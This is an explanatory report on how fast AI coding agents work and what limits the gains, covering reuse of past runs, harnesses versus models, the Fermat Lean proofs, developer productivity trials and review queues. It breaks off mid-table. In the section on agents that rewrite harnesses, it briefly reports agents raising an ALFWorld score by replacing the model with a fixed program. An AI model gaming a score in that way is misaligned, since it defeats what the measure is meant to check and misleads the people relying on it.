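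Measured savings from past runs are mostly smaller than in the formula's example. In Ren and Wang's experiment with everyday app tasks, using records of earlier runs cut average time by 9.1%. *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports a similar saving on the same benchmark. Its method finds sequences of actions that recur in past runs. When a faster model has already carried out such a sequence, the agent accepts the results without having the main model choose each step again. Speculating on single actions cut the time by 40.37%, and accepting whole sequences cut it by a further 7.64%.

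The whole-sequence method slightly reduced accuracy, which can cancel such a small gain. If an agent retries the tasks it fails, a 7.64% saving disappears once the agent's success rate falls from 70% to about 64.7%.

The comparison for project setup is larger but less controlled. MEnvAgent finds the environment of a similar project it has already set up and adapts it. In Shi and colleagues' tests with three models, it averaged 48, 49 and 27 minutes, compared with 67, 60 and 65 for SWE-Builder, which starts from scratch. MEnvAgent was 1.2 to 2.4 times as fast, but the systems differ in other ways, so reuse may not explain the whole difference. SpecBuild was faster than both without using stored environments.

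Stored text seems to be most useful within the session that produced it. When Lee and colleagues limited AgSpec's session text to the current model call, the model accepted 39–51% fewer copied tokens per draft. But keeping opened project files from one session to the next changed that number by 0.5% or less. This result applies to copied text rather than procedures, and keeping files could help more if many sessions worked on the same project.

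Outdated patterns can also waste time. A skill file might list a test command that the project has since replaced. The agent runs it, waits for it to fail, and then has to find the right one. This can happen because the agent will follow a skill file that merely looks relevant. Prompt caching avoids this mistake by requiring an exact match, and speculation avoids it by checking each guess against the real result.

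The formula can include these mistakes. Let w be the share of stored patterns that turn out to be wrong when the agent uses them, and D the extra time needed to discover and undo the damage:

T = h[C + w(F + D)] + (1 − h)F

Suppose a third of the patterns are wrong in the example with a 2.2x speedup. If the agent notices as soon as it tries one, D is zero and the speedup falls to 1.5x. If each mistake takes as long to find and undo as the original job, the speedup is only 1.16x, and it disappears once 45% of the patterns are wrong. A quick check before each use could prevent most of this loss. If it took 5% of the full time and caught every outdated pattern, the speedup would return to about 1.5x.

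## Do harness improvements multiply with gains from better models?

On ordinary bug fixing, the combined speedup from a better harness and a better model seems to be smaller than the product of their separate speedups, because both prevent many of the same failures. On longer tasks, some harness features help only strong models, while others become unnecessary once the model improves.

### What a harness changes

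As *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines it, a harness controls what the model sees, how its actions are carried out and when the run ends. It can change almost every term in the formula for expected time, E = N × (k/r + u)/p, except r, the speed at which the model writes. A tool that reads five files in one call reduces N, the number of steps. Running independent tools at once reduces u, the waiting time per step. A final check can raise p, the success rate, but adds a step. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) points out that a stopping rule can lose the whole task by ending the run too early or waste time by ending it too late.

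Better models also improve N and p, so their gains can overlap with those from the harness. Suppose a harness keeps a task list so that the agent doesn't repeat finished work. If a new model avoids repeating work without the list, the list no longer saves any steps. A harness that makes the tests run faster would still help, because a better model doesn't shorten a test run.

Some harnesses aren't meant to shorten tasks. LMSYS's *Infer-forge* describes an internal system for engineers who work on model-serving software. It fixes each task's goal and acceptance test before work starts, and keeps records so that another session can continue. Its developers don't promise that every task will finish faster. Between April and July, one engineer's peak number of simultaneous tasks rose from 2 to 9, a gain in throughput.

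### The same model in different harnesses

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) ran seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. It also reran the same combinations to see how much results vary by chance. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode.

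Harnesses made a larger difference with some other models. With Qwen3.8-27B on the easier tasks, OpenCode finished 8 to 9 points behind the other harnesses. OpenCode does not ask a model to continue when an answer hits the length limit. 34 of Qwen's attempts ended at that limit, and 33 of those failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points.

Changing the harness affected cost the most. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per task in the most expensive harness as in the cheapest, while for Opus 5.5 the difference was 8%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) also found that the harness's effect depended on the model. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another, but GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three harnesses.

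Liu and Han mention that when they ran the Qwen models on their own servers, Claude Code's steps took about twice as long as those of the other harnesses because of how its prompts interacted with the server's cache. A harness's speed can therefore depend on whose servers run the model, though Liu and Han did not set out to compare task times.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) found a large gain from changing context handling alone. The new version of the harness shortened old tool results as the context filled up, and responded when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With eight minutes per attempt, the agent solved 72 of 169 tasks instead of 43. If every attempt had used all eight minutes, agent time per solved task would have fallen from 31 minutes to 19. The same version also helped three other models without retuning. But Lewis limited the context to 20,480 tokens, while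 the median step in *TraceLab* reused about 119,000, so much of the gain may come from easing a shortage of context space that most developers' agents don't have.

Ordinary harness development has a weaker record. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of the Qwen Code harness on 50 bugs, using the same model throughout. Later releases did not solve significantly more bugs, but used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. Fifty bugs are too few to rule out a gain of several percentage points, but such a gain would save time only if it outweighed the time spent on the extra tool calls.

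### Improving both at once

Testing whether harness and model improvements multiply requires results for the old and new model in both the old and new harness. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects such results from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard for two Claude models released in 2025. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
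| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 70.4% |

If all attempts took equally long and agents could retry, the better harness alone would make the agent 66.4/52.8 = 1.26x faster per solved task, and the better model alone 1.23x. Those gains would multiply to 1.55x, but the two together give only 70.4/52.8 = 1.33x. A 1.55x speedup would require solving 82% of the tasks. Later models have passed that score, so the benchmark's ceiling can't fully explain the shortfall. It seems more likely that the better harness and the better model each helped the agent solve many of the same tasks.

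Hu and colleagues' own experiments on another set of bugs, SWE-bench Pro, showed a similar pattern. OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank from about 6 points with the weakest of five Qwen models to 2.7 with the strongest. Among DeepSeek models, OpenCode helped the weakest very little and the middle ones most. With the strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the two harnesses solved 34.3% and 33.7% of the bugs.

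Harnesses that give equal scores can still differ in speed, though. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 32 steps per task in OpenCode and 62 in mini-SWE-agent. In OpenCode it wrote 44% less text but made 17% more tool calls, because OpenCode let it make several calls in one step. If the model spent 60% of its time in mini-SWE-agent writing and 40% running tools, OpenCode would take 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.4 × 1.17 = 0.80 times as long, a speedup of about 1.24x. The speedup would be larger if calls in the same step ran in parallel. So a harness can keep making a strong model faster after it has stopped raising the model's score.

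On ProgramBench, a more open-ended benchmark where agents rebuild whole programs, Hu and colleagues found that only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode. Weaker models may not be able to use its extra tools well. When a harness helps only better models, improving both the model and the harness could produce a larger gain than the product of their separate gains.

Hu and colleagues also added five kinds of component to mini-SWE-agent and tested them on ProgramBench. With Qwen3.7-Max, file tools raised the score by 4.6 points and sub-agents designed for the task raised it by 5.9, but all the components together raised it by only 7.4. The agent with all the components also took 28% more steps and wrote 38% more text than mini-SWE-agent, so it was probably slower. Compressing the context cut steps by 41% but lowered the score by 4.9 points.

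Components can also depend on each other. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) found that adding a ledger alone to a small model's harness made no measurable difference. A developer who tested only that change would have discarded it. But adding the ledger together with a file of lessons raised the score by 0.092 on new tasks.

Researchers disagree about whether harnesses help weak or strong models more, partly because they measure gains differently. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* tested models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters and reproduced opposite conclusions by changing the estimator. Suppose a harness raises a weak model's success rate from 10% to 20% and a strong one's from 60% to 75%. The strong model gains more percentage points, but the ratio of success rates is the better measure for questions about speed, because the weak model's expected time per solved task halves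 while the strong model's falls by a fifth.

### Agents that rewrite harnesses

Since a harness is software, a coding agent can revise it. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied one method for doing this, Meta-Harness, in *Elicitation or Expansion?* In each of 20 rounds, Claude Opus 5 read the code, scores and run records of earlier versions of the harness, then proposed up to two new ones. The researchers chose a version by its score on one set of tasks and tested it on another. The smaller model that did the tasks stayed the same throughout.

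On LawBench, where the model predicts the criminal charges in a case, the chosen harness raised GPT-OSS-20B's success on the first try by 25 points. That put the smaller model 16 points above the much larger GPT-OSS-120B in the original harness. But 21 of the 25 points came from cases that the smaller model could already solve at least once in 64 tries. When both models had 64 tries, the larger one solved 60% of cases and the smaller one 56%. The new harness mostly reduced the need for retries, which saves time if something can detect a wrong answer, but it let the model solve few new cases.

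A harness can let a model do more by changing what information the model finds. One test question was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness repeated the question as its second search and never found the right page in 128 attempts. The revised harness searched for the name it had just found, reached the page 125 times and answered correctly 122 times.

These gains did not carry over well to new kinds of task. Kim, Seo and colleagues tested the revised harness that had done well on LawBench on three new classification datasets. With 64 tries, it solved 6, 8 and 11 percentage points fewer questions than the original harness. The revised harness chose its prompt according to the number and length of the possible labels. That rule sent banking questions, which have exactly one right label, to a prompt that allowed several, as a legal case might need, so the model gave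 two labels instead of one.

An agent that optimizes a score can also remove the problem the score was supposed to measure. In *AGL-SKILL* (2026), agents revised other agents for ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. Almost every run replaced the model with a fixed program that made no model calls. This raised the score, and such a program should be very fast, but it only works for ALFWorld's tasks. That might suit a company that repeats one job, but it wouldn't help a developer whose tasks keep changing.

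A harness that fits one model may also hurt the next. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) had models build harnesses for software security tasks, then swapped the harnesses between models. Each model did best with its own harness. One swap lowered a model's success rate by 12.2 points. Another raised Gemma-4-31B's rate by 24.5 points, less than the 32.2 points it gained with the harness built for it.

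Building a harness took a few hundred training episodes. If 300 episodes take 10 minutes each and the harness saves 2 minutes per task, the agents have to complete 1,500 tasks to make up the time. A team that changes models every few months might not complete that many on one model. *DarwinX* (2026) moved a harness selected on a GPT model to a Claude model without changes, but did not measure how much of the gain remained. If little remains, teams have to spend time revising the harness for every new model.

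### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

Anthropic changed both the model and the harness between its two computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, but translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, remained a large project. A team of agents completed the translation in August 2026, and Anthropic published the result in September. In November, Anthropic described a second run with a newer model.

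| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Internal model comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Coordination | Prove2Me, a platform for computer-checked mathematics | Git and a shared database |
| Direction | Occasional instructions from a researcher | One lead agent, with 19 automatic reminders |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
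| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |

Prove2Me seems to have been essential to the first run. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, early attempts without it failed because agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The platform kept a graph of which statements depended on which, so agents could see what to prove next. It stored statements and proofs in separate files, which made Lean's checks faster. It also described each statement in ordinary language so that agents could find and reuse it. People occasionally set priorities, but according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, they wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

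The second team worked without Prove2Me or a researcher directing it, but Martin reports that it received 60 statements to prove (the theorem itself and 59 milestones), a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, the necessary definitions, and 47 lemmas already proved in the first run. The agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. Their proof was one-seventh as long as the first.

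Eleven days is 264 hours, so the second run was 264/28.7 = 9.2 times as fast. We can split this gain into two factors because time equals the number of tokens divided by tokens per hour. The second run used a third of the tokens, a factor of 3, and produced about 70 million tokens an hour compared with 23 million, a factor of 3.1. These multiply to 9.2 by definition, so we can't infer from the calculation what caused either one.

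Output rose much less than the number of agents. Even if "dozens" meant 99, the second team was ten times as large but wrote only 3.1 times as many tokens per hour, so each agent wrote less than a third as much. In the second run, the average agent wrote 19 tokens per second, well below the 52.8 that Claude Opus 5 can generate. Agents probably spent much of their time waiting for Lean, for instructions or for one another. Faster models may also explain part of the 3.1-fold increase. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that the 5.2 models generate tokens up to 30% faster than the 5.1 models. A full 30% would leave a factor of 2.4 for everything else, including the extra agents.

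The saving in tokens has just as many possible causes. A better model may have taken fewer wrong turns. The milestones gave the agents direction, and the 47 lemmas saved them some work. The times for both runs also exclude preparation. Failed attempts before the first run contributed about 7% of the final proof's lines, not counting boilerplate. Before the second run, Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of its trial runs with 100 agents because the agents exhausted the resources of the machine they shared. It then gave every agent a separate virtual machine.

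At least five things changed between the runs: the model, the team size, the platform, the human direction and the starting material. With only one run of each setup, it's impossible to tell how much of the 9.2x came from the model. Testing every combination would take 32 runs, plus repeats to measure chance variation. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, 2 billion tokens cost $80,000, so 32 runs of that size would cost about $2.6 million.

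### When a model replaces part of its harness

The second team's success without Prove2Me suggests that a better model can take over work that a harness used to do. Suppose Prove2Me made the older model three times as fast, and the newer model without Prove2Me was also three times as fast as the older model alone. If the gains multiplied, the newer model with Prove2Me would be nine times as fast as the older model alone. If the newer model could already keep track of the project, adding Prove2Me might not make it any faster. Anthropic has not published a run of Fable 5.2 with Prove2Me, which would test whether the gains multiply.

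*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) predicts this kind of replacement for components that compensate for a model's weaknesses, such as detailed instructions. Components that organize work or limit each agent's context are more likely to survive. The second run partly fits this distinction. It dropped the specialized platform but kept some of its functions. The database recorded who was doing what, and the list of milestones partly replaced the dependency graph. The harness became more general, and the virtual machines made it larger in one respect.

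Prove2Me's separate files might still have helped the newer model, because they made Lean compile faster and a better model does not change how long the computer takes to check the same code. A harness improvement that reduces waiting should keep its value when the model improves, while one that prevents mistakes loses value as the model makes fewer of them. Reducing waiting can even matter more with a faster model, as with caching.

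### Why proofs divide better than programs

An agent needs to know only a theorem's statement to use it. Agents can therefore build on a lemma before anyone has proved it, and many can work at once on steps that depend on each other. Software teams try to do the same with agreed interfaces, but those rarely cover everything, as Kimi Code's mismatched file permissions showed.

Lean also checks every step of a proof automatically, and later proofs of other statements cannot invalidate a proof it has accepted. Program features are less isolated, and late changes to Carlini's compiler often broke existing features. Software tests can miss such breaks because they check only a sample of a program's behavior.

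Even in mathematics, agents can waste time by proving the wrong things. In the first Fermat run, agents usually checked that a statement was true before others worked on it, and caught several false ones early. They also misjudged difficulty. On the fourth day, one agent noticed that a lemma labeled as a few days' work depended on a result the project had estimated would take months.

A proof also has to be correct only once, while most software has to remain easy to change. The first Fermat proof ran to 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main Lean library. Most of it isn't in a form that could be merged into Mathlib, but nobody needs to add features to it. *The Coming Loop* similarly argues that unattended loops work well for porting code and trying out performance improvements, but produce code that is too complex and defensive for a project someone has to maintain.

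## How much faster do developers work with agents?

On most software that somebody has to maintain, a developer still chooses the task, directs the agent and checks the result, so the developer's speedup can be much smaller than the agent's. Measuring the developer's speedup requires knowing how long the same work would have taken without AI, and developers' estimates of that can be badly wrong.

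### The 2025 trial

The best-known experiment found that AI made developers slower. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a trial for METR with 16 open-source developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks from large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided whether to allow AI on each task. When they did, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

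Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts' predictions were further off than the developers', with economists expecting a 39% reduction in time and machine learning researchers 38%.

Becker and colleagues fixed the list of tasks in METR's trial before randomly choosing which ones allowed AI, because AI can inflate other measures of output. Earlier field experiments had counted lines of code or pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. These counts can rise without more work getting done if developers write longer code or split one change into several. In METR's trial, developers who could use AI wrote 47% more code for each hour a task was expected to take, but they took longer to finish.

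Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and check them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Waiting took only 4% of their time, so a model that answered instantly would have cut the 119 minutes to about 114.

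The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew well, which suggests that AI helped less when they already knew what to change. Becker and colleagues note that their results are consistent with large speedups on new projects or unfamiliar code. The models are also long out of date, so the 19% slowdown is weak evidence of how fast developers work with AI today. The gap between felt and measured speed still matters because many later estimates rely on developers' self-reports.

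### Missing tasks

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, a speedup of 1.22x, and the new ones took 4% less, a speedup of 1.04x. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

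METR (2026) considers both estimates unreliable and probably too low, mainly because of selection bias, since the people and tasks that stayed in the study differed from those that didn't. A growing share of developers refused to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part. Of the developers METR surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

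Holding back one such task can hide most of the gain. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.9 with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. All ten take 38 hours by hand and 19.1 with AI, a speedup of about 2x. Without the tenth, the speedup is 1.05x.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) tried to estimate the size of this bias from METR's published data. TFD found that AI saved 12% of the time on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half of the work was missing and that the missing half resembled the most favorable cases in the data. This raised the estimated overall saving from 6% to about 20%, a speedup of 1.25x. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favored a large effect, but AI could still have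 sped up the missing tasks much more than any task in the study.

Some developers also abandoned tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they mostly gave up on the hardest tasks, the tasks they finished would make working without AI look faster than it was.

METR also had trouble measuring how long each task took, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, or 20 minutes of the developer's attention plus 40 minutes of waiting with an agent. The agent saves no time from start to finish, but a developer who always has another task to turn to and loses no time switching can complete three tasks per hour. A time log could therefore show a speedup of 1x or 3x for the same day, depending on whether the developer counts the waiting.

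METR's *Progress Report* (2026) still concludes that newer models speed developers up, and calls the acceleration "material", though it relies on conversations with participants as well as the trial. METR's fixed-task pilot in November avoided part of the problem by comparing two models, so nobody had to work without AI. The 1.8x speedup it found is therefore the gain from using a newer model, and doesn't show how much faster developers are than they would be by hand.

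### Three times faster at different work

Studies of developers also disagree because they measure different things. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed research on AI coding assistants and found 187 measures of productivity or related outcomes. A typical study used five. The difference between speed and value matters especially for agents.

In *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, how much AI had increased the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working 3x as fast with AI. METR asked about value in three ways, and the median answers ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

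Both sets of answers could be correct, because people choose different tasks once they have AI. METR (2026) gives an example in *Task Substitution and Uplift*. An engineer writes documents, which take 1 hour each with or without AI, and makes code changes, which take 5 hours each by hand and 1 hour with AI. If the engineer splits an 8-hour day evenly between the two, the day's output changes as follows.

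| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 4 | 4 |
| Code changes | 0.8 | 4 |

The old day's output would take 4.8 hours with AI instead of 8, a speedup of 1.67x. The new day's output would take 24 hours by hand, a speedup of 3x. The engineer can truthfully report working three times as fast, but without AI, nobody would have spent 20 of those 24 hours on four code changes.

The gain in value depends on how much the extra changes are worth. In the example, METR assumes that value is the square root of the product of documents and changes, so each extra change adds less value unless the number of documents also increases. Value then rises from √(4 × 0.8) = 1.79 to √(4 × 4) = 4, a 2.24x gain. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives the general rule that the gain in value lies between the speedup on the old tasks and the speedup on the new ones.

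The rule assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to get the most value. The developers in the 2025 trial did not know whether AI was saving them time. Someone who misjudges the benefit could spend hours on work that nobody needs, and the gain in value could fall below both speedups.

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that people do only because AI has made it quick. For example, an academic might spend 4 hours of a 40-hour week making a small website that would have taken 120 hours without AI. Even if AI didn't speed up the other 36 hours of work, the week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the academic is 3.9x as fast. The website may add very little to the value of the week's research.

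The survey's value figures may still be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have unusually strong views about AI. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the 2025 trial, or they may have overcorrected. METR also examined the claims of seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work from only two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains.

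Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3x as valuable in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and expected 2.5x by March 2027. METR's original trial was under way in March 2025, and developers in it felt faster but were slower. The survey covered different people and a wider range of work, so 1.3x could be right for its respondents. But it is also roughly the estimate we would expect if they had overestimated AI's benefit as the developers in the trial did.

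### Estimates for AI companies

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, defines the speedup as how much faster everyone would have to work without AI for the company to be as well off as it is with AI. This definition avoids counting Cadillac tasks at the full time they would take by hand. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt estimates that the engineering speedup at leading AI companies was about 1.4x at the start of 2026, and 1.6x at OpenAI and Anthropic by the start of April. Engineering here includes meetings and deciding what to build as well as writing code.

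Greenblatt thinks people's current work might take 3 to 20 times as long without AI. The 1.6x figure is lower partly because agents' code tends to be sloppier and less well understood. These figures are Greenblatt's best guesses. Greenblatt expects Anthropic to be gaining more than OpenAI, and OpenAI substantially more than Google DeepMind.

Later in April, after Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model, Greenblatt raised the estimate for research engineering at Anthropic to about 1.75x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the speedup for all of the company's labor at about 1.55x, again with low confidence.

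Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the median researcher there said they were 2x as productive with Opus 4.6, and that the average for Mythos was 4x. Greenblatt points out that Anthropic published almost nothing about how it asked the question. The 4x could be consistent with Greenblatt's 1.55x if employees were thinking about how long their current tasks would take without AI, but the two estimates conflict if they meant that AI was as useful as working four times as fast at everything.

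Anthropic has also published a count of its code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers merged eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tries to work out how large the true gain might be with a standard formula from economics:

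U = M^β

M is the increase in code, β is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding, and U is the increase in the value of their work. If β is one half and AI helps with nothing else, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

This is more than Amdahl's law seems to allow, because even infinitely fast coding could make the old mix of work only 2x faster. In Kwa's formula, researchers can change the mix by using more code in place of other work, such as running an extra experiment instead of reasoning about the likely result. If they could never do that, they would have had no use for eight times as much code.

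The estimated overall productivity gain changes little if code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other work. If it is a worse substitute, researchers would have shifted time away from coding, so coding must have become about 23x faster for them to produce eight times as much code. The time freed for other work still makes them 2.75x as productive. If it is a better substitute, they would have spent more time coding, so a 4.8x coding speedup is enough to explain the increase, and they are 2.91x as productive overall.

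A larger uncertainty is how much a line of AI-written code is worth. In METR's 2025 trial, completed changes were roughly 1.8 times as long when developers could use AI, though that estimate is imprecise. Adjusting for this would reduce Anthropic's increase from 8x to 4.4x. A version of Kwa's model in which AI speeds up routine code more than important code would then give a gain of 1.84x to 2.08x. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5x, but others at METR disagree. The calculation also assumes that researchers choose their work well, and Kwa notes that some may write extra code because they enjoy using agents to do it.

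### Days with more than 24 hours of work

Another approach is to have a language model estimate how long finished work would have taken by hand. Amy Deng of METR (2026) tried this on 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven METR staff in January 2026. For each person, Deng divided the estimate by the time the person spent working with the agent. The results ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. The person with the highest result averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52.

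Deng treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the true gain. On most of the sessions Deng used to test the method, the model gave higher estimates of the time needed by hand than people did. Without AI, one staff member would have skipped nearly half of the sampled work, measured by its estimated time by hand. The sessions also leave out work done without agents. Suppose someone spends 4 hours coding at 4x and 4 hours in meetings. That day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, a speedup of 2.5x. But if they also spent 4 hours on each before using AI, AI would shorten that earlier day's work only from 8 hours to 5, a speedup of 1.6x.

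The research group Epoch AI adapted Deng's method to the source code of Codex, which OpenAI publishes. Three models estimated how long each merged pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and Epoch used the middle estimate. It divided those hours equally among the days on which the contributor recorded changes for that pull request. The table covers 41 core contributors. A contributor-day is one day of recorded work by one person.

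| Quarter | Contributor-days | 12 hours or more of estimated work | 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of contributor-days had at least 24 hours of estimated work, more than anyone could have done by hand in a day. The share was 2.0% a year earlier, but that was only two contributor-days, so the increase since late 2025 is better evidence of a trend. Three-quarters of contributor-days in the latest quarter had less than 12 hours of estimated work. If the engineers worked 8 hours on Codex on those days, the implied speedup was below 1.5x, though some of their work may not appear in the public code.

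Epoch considers its estimates an upper bound on the time saved because they measure how long it would take to reproduce exactly what the engineers built without agents. Suppose an agent adds a feature in an afternoon with 2,000 lines of code that would take 30 hours to write by hand. An engineer without an agent might have written a simpler version in 10 hours, or skipped the feature. The agent then saved at most 10 hours, or none if the engineer would have skipped the feature.

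The method can also overstate how much work was done on a given day. If an engineer plans a change on Monday and Tuesday but records all the code on Wednesday, the method assigns all the hours to Wednesday. The models' estimates are also rough. For the median pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, and Epoch had no human estimates to check them against. A constant error would not create an upward trend, but the trend could be partly spurious if agents' code became longer over the year and the models' estimates rose with its length even when the work didn't increase.

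Estimates based on merged code also miss time that developers lose later because they don't fully understand what an agent wrote. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people built websites either with agents or mostly by hand, then answered questions about their code and extended it. Agents made them more productive but left them with a poorer understanding of the code.

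## Why does faster coding not shorten delivery as much?

A software change usually spends most of its delivery time waiting for people, and a faster agent does little to shorten those waits. In the checkout example, the agent writes a patch in 20 minutes, but the repair takes three days to reach customers. The table breaks down those 72 hours by step, again with invented figures.

| Step | Wait beforehand | Work |
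|---|---|---|
| Specification: decide what should happen when a payment times out | 15 h | 1 h |
| Coding: the agent writes the patch | none | 20 min |
| Review: another developer reads the patch | 23 h | 40 min |
| Testing: try the patch with the rest of the shop | 3 h | 1 h |
| Security approval: check a change that affects payments | 19 h | 1 h |
| Deployment: release the patch to customers | 7 h | 1 h |

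The repair takes 72 hours, of which 5 are work and 67 are waiting. The agent writes the patch in 20 minutes. A developer would need 2 hours to write it by hand, and the whole repair would then take 73 hours and 40 minutes. The agent codes six times as fast but shortens delivery by only about 2%.

Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams, lists similar bottlenecks. In slides for a Stanford course, the computer scientist Andrew Ng expects the first step, deciding what to build, to become the new bottleneck because teams that build quickly need to make more of these decisions. He estimates the gain from AI at tenfold for prototypes but perhaps 50% for production software. These are rough impressions, but the gap makes sense because a prototype can skip security approval and most of the review.

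### Why review queues grow so quickly

Agents can also make the wait for review longer by sending more changes to the same reviewers. Chen and Stratton (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* that coding agents raised the number of pull requests by 23%.

Let s be the average time a review takes, λ the number of changes that arrive per hour, and W the average time from submitting a change to the end of its review. On average, λW changes are waiting or under review at any moment, a result known as Little's law. A new change has to wait for those and then for its own review:

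W = s + λW × s, which gives W = s/(1 − ρ)

Here ρ = λs is the share of the reviewer's available time spent on reviews. The formula assumes one reviewer, changes that arrive at random, and review times that vary widely.

If a review takes 30 minutes, W is 1 hour when the reviewer is busy half the time, 2 hours at 75%, 5 hours at 90% and 10 hours at 95%. The effect of 23% more pull requests depends on how busy the reviewer already was. At 50%, W rises from 1 hour to 1.3 hours. At 75%, it rises from 2 hours to about 6.5. A reviewer who was already busy more than 81% of the time can't keep up, so the queue keeps growing.

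Longer reviews have the same effect as more submissions, because ρ is the submission rate multiplied by the average review time. If the reviewer who was busy 75% of the time gets 23% more changes and each takes 10% longer to review, ρ reaches 101%.

When coding speeds up, teams find more reviewers, read less carefully or let changes pile up. The trade publication LeadDev quotes the technology chief of &above, an AI company, who says that its projects used to have three or four pull requests open at once and now have more than 20. That number alone doesn't show how long each one stays open, which also depends on how many the project finishes a day. By Little's law, the average would rise from about one day to about five if the project still finishes four a day, but would stay at about one day if it now finishes 20.

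### More code at 718 firms

Chen and Stratton used Jellyfish's records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The records cover about 300 million work events by 700,000 workers, including code changes on GitHub, tasks in the issue tracker Jira and meetings in Google Calendar.

The firms adopted AI at different times, so recent adopters can be compared with firms that haven't adopted it yet. If pull requests rise by 30% among recent adopters and by 7% among the others over the same months, the estimated effect of agents is the difference, 23 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if pull requests in both groups would have followed similar trends without agents. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take, which has little to do with how fast a firm is growing. The estimate would be wrong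 if firms tended to adopt agents just as they began other efforts to raise output.

The study looks separately at coding assistants, which suggest code as a developer types or answer questions, and at agents.

| Outcome | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
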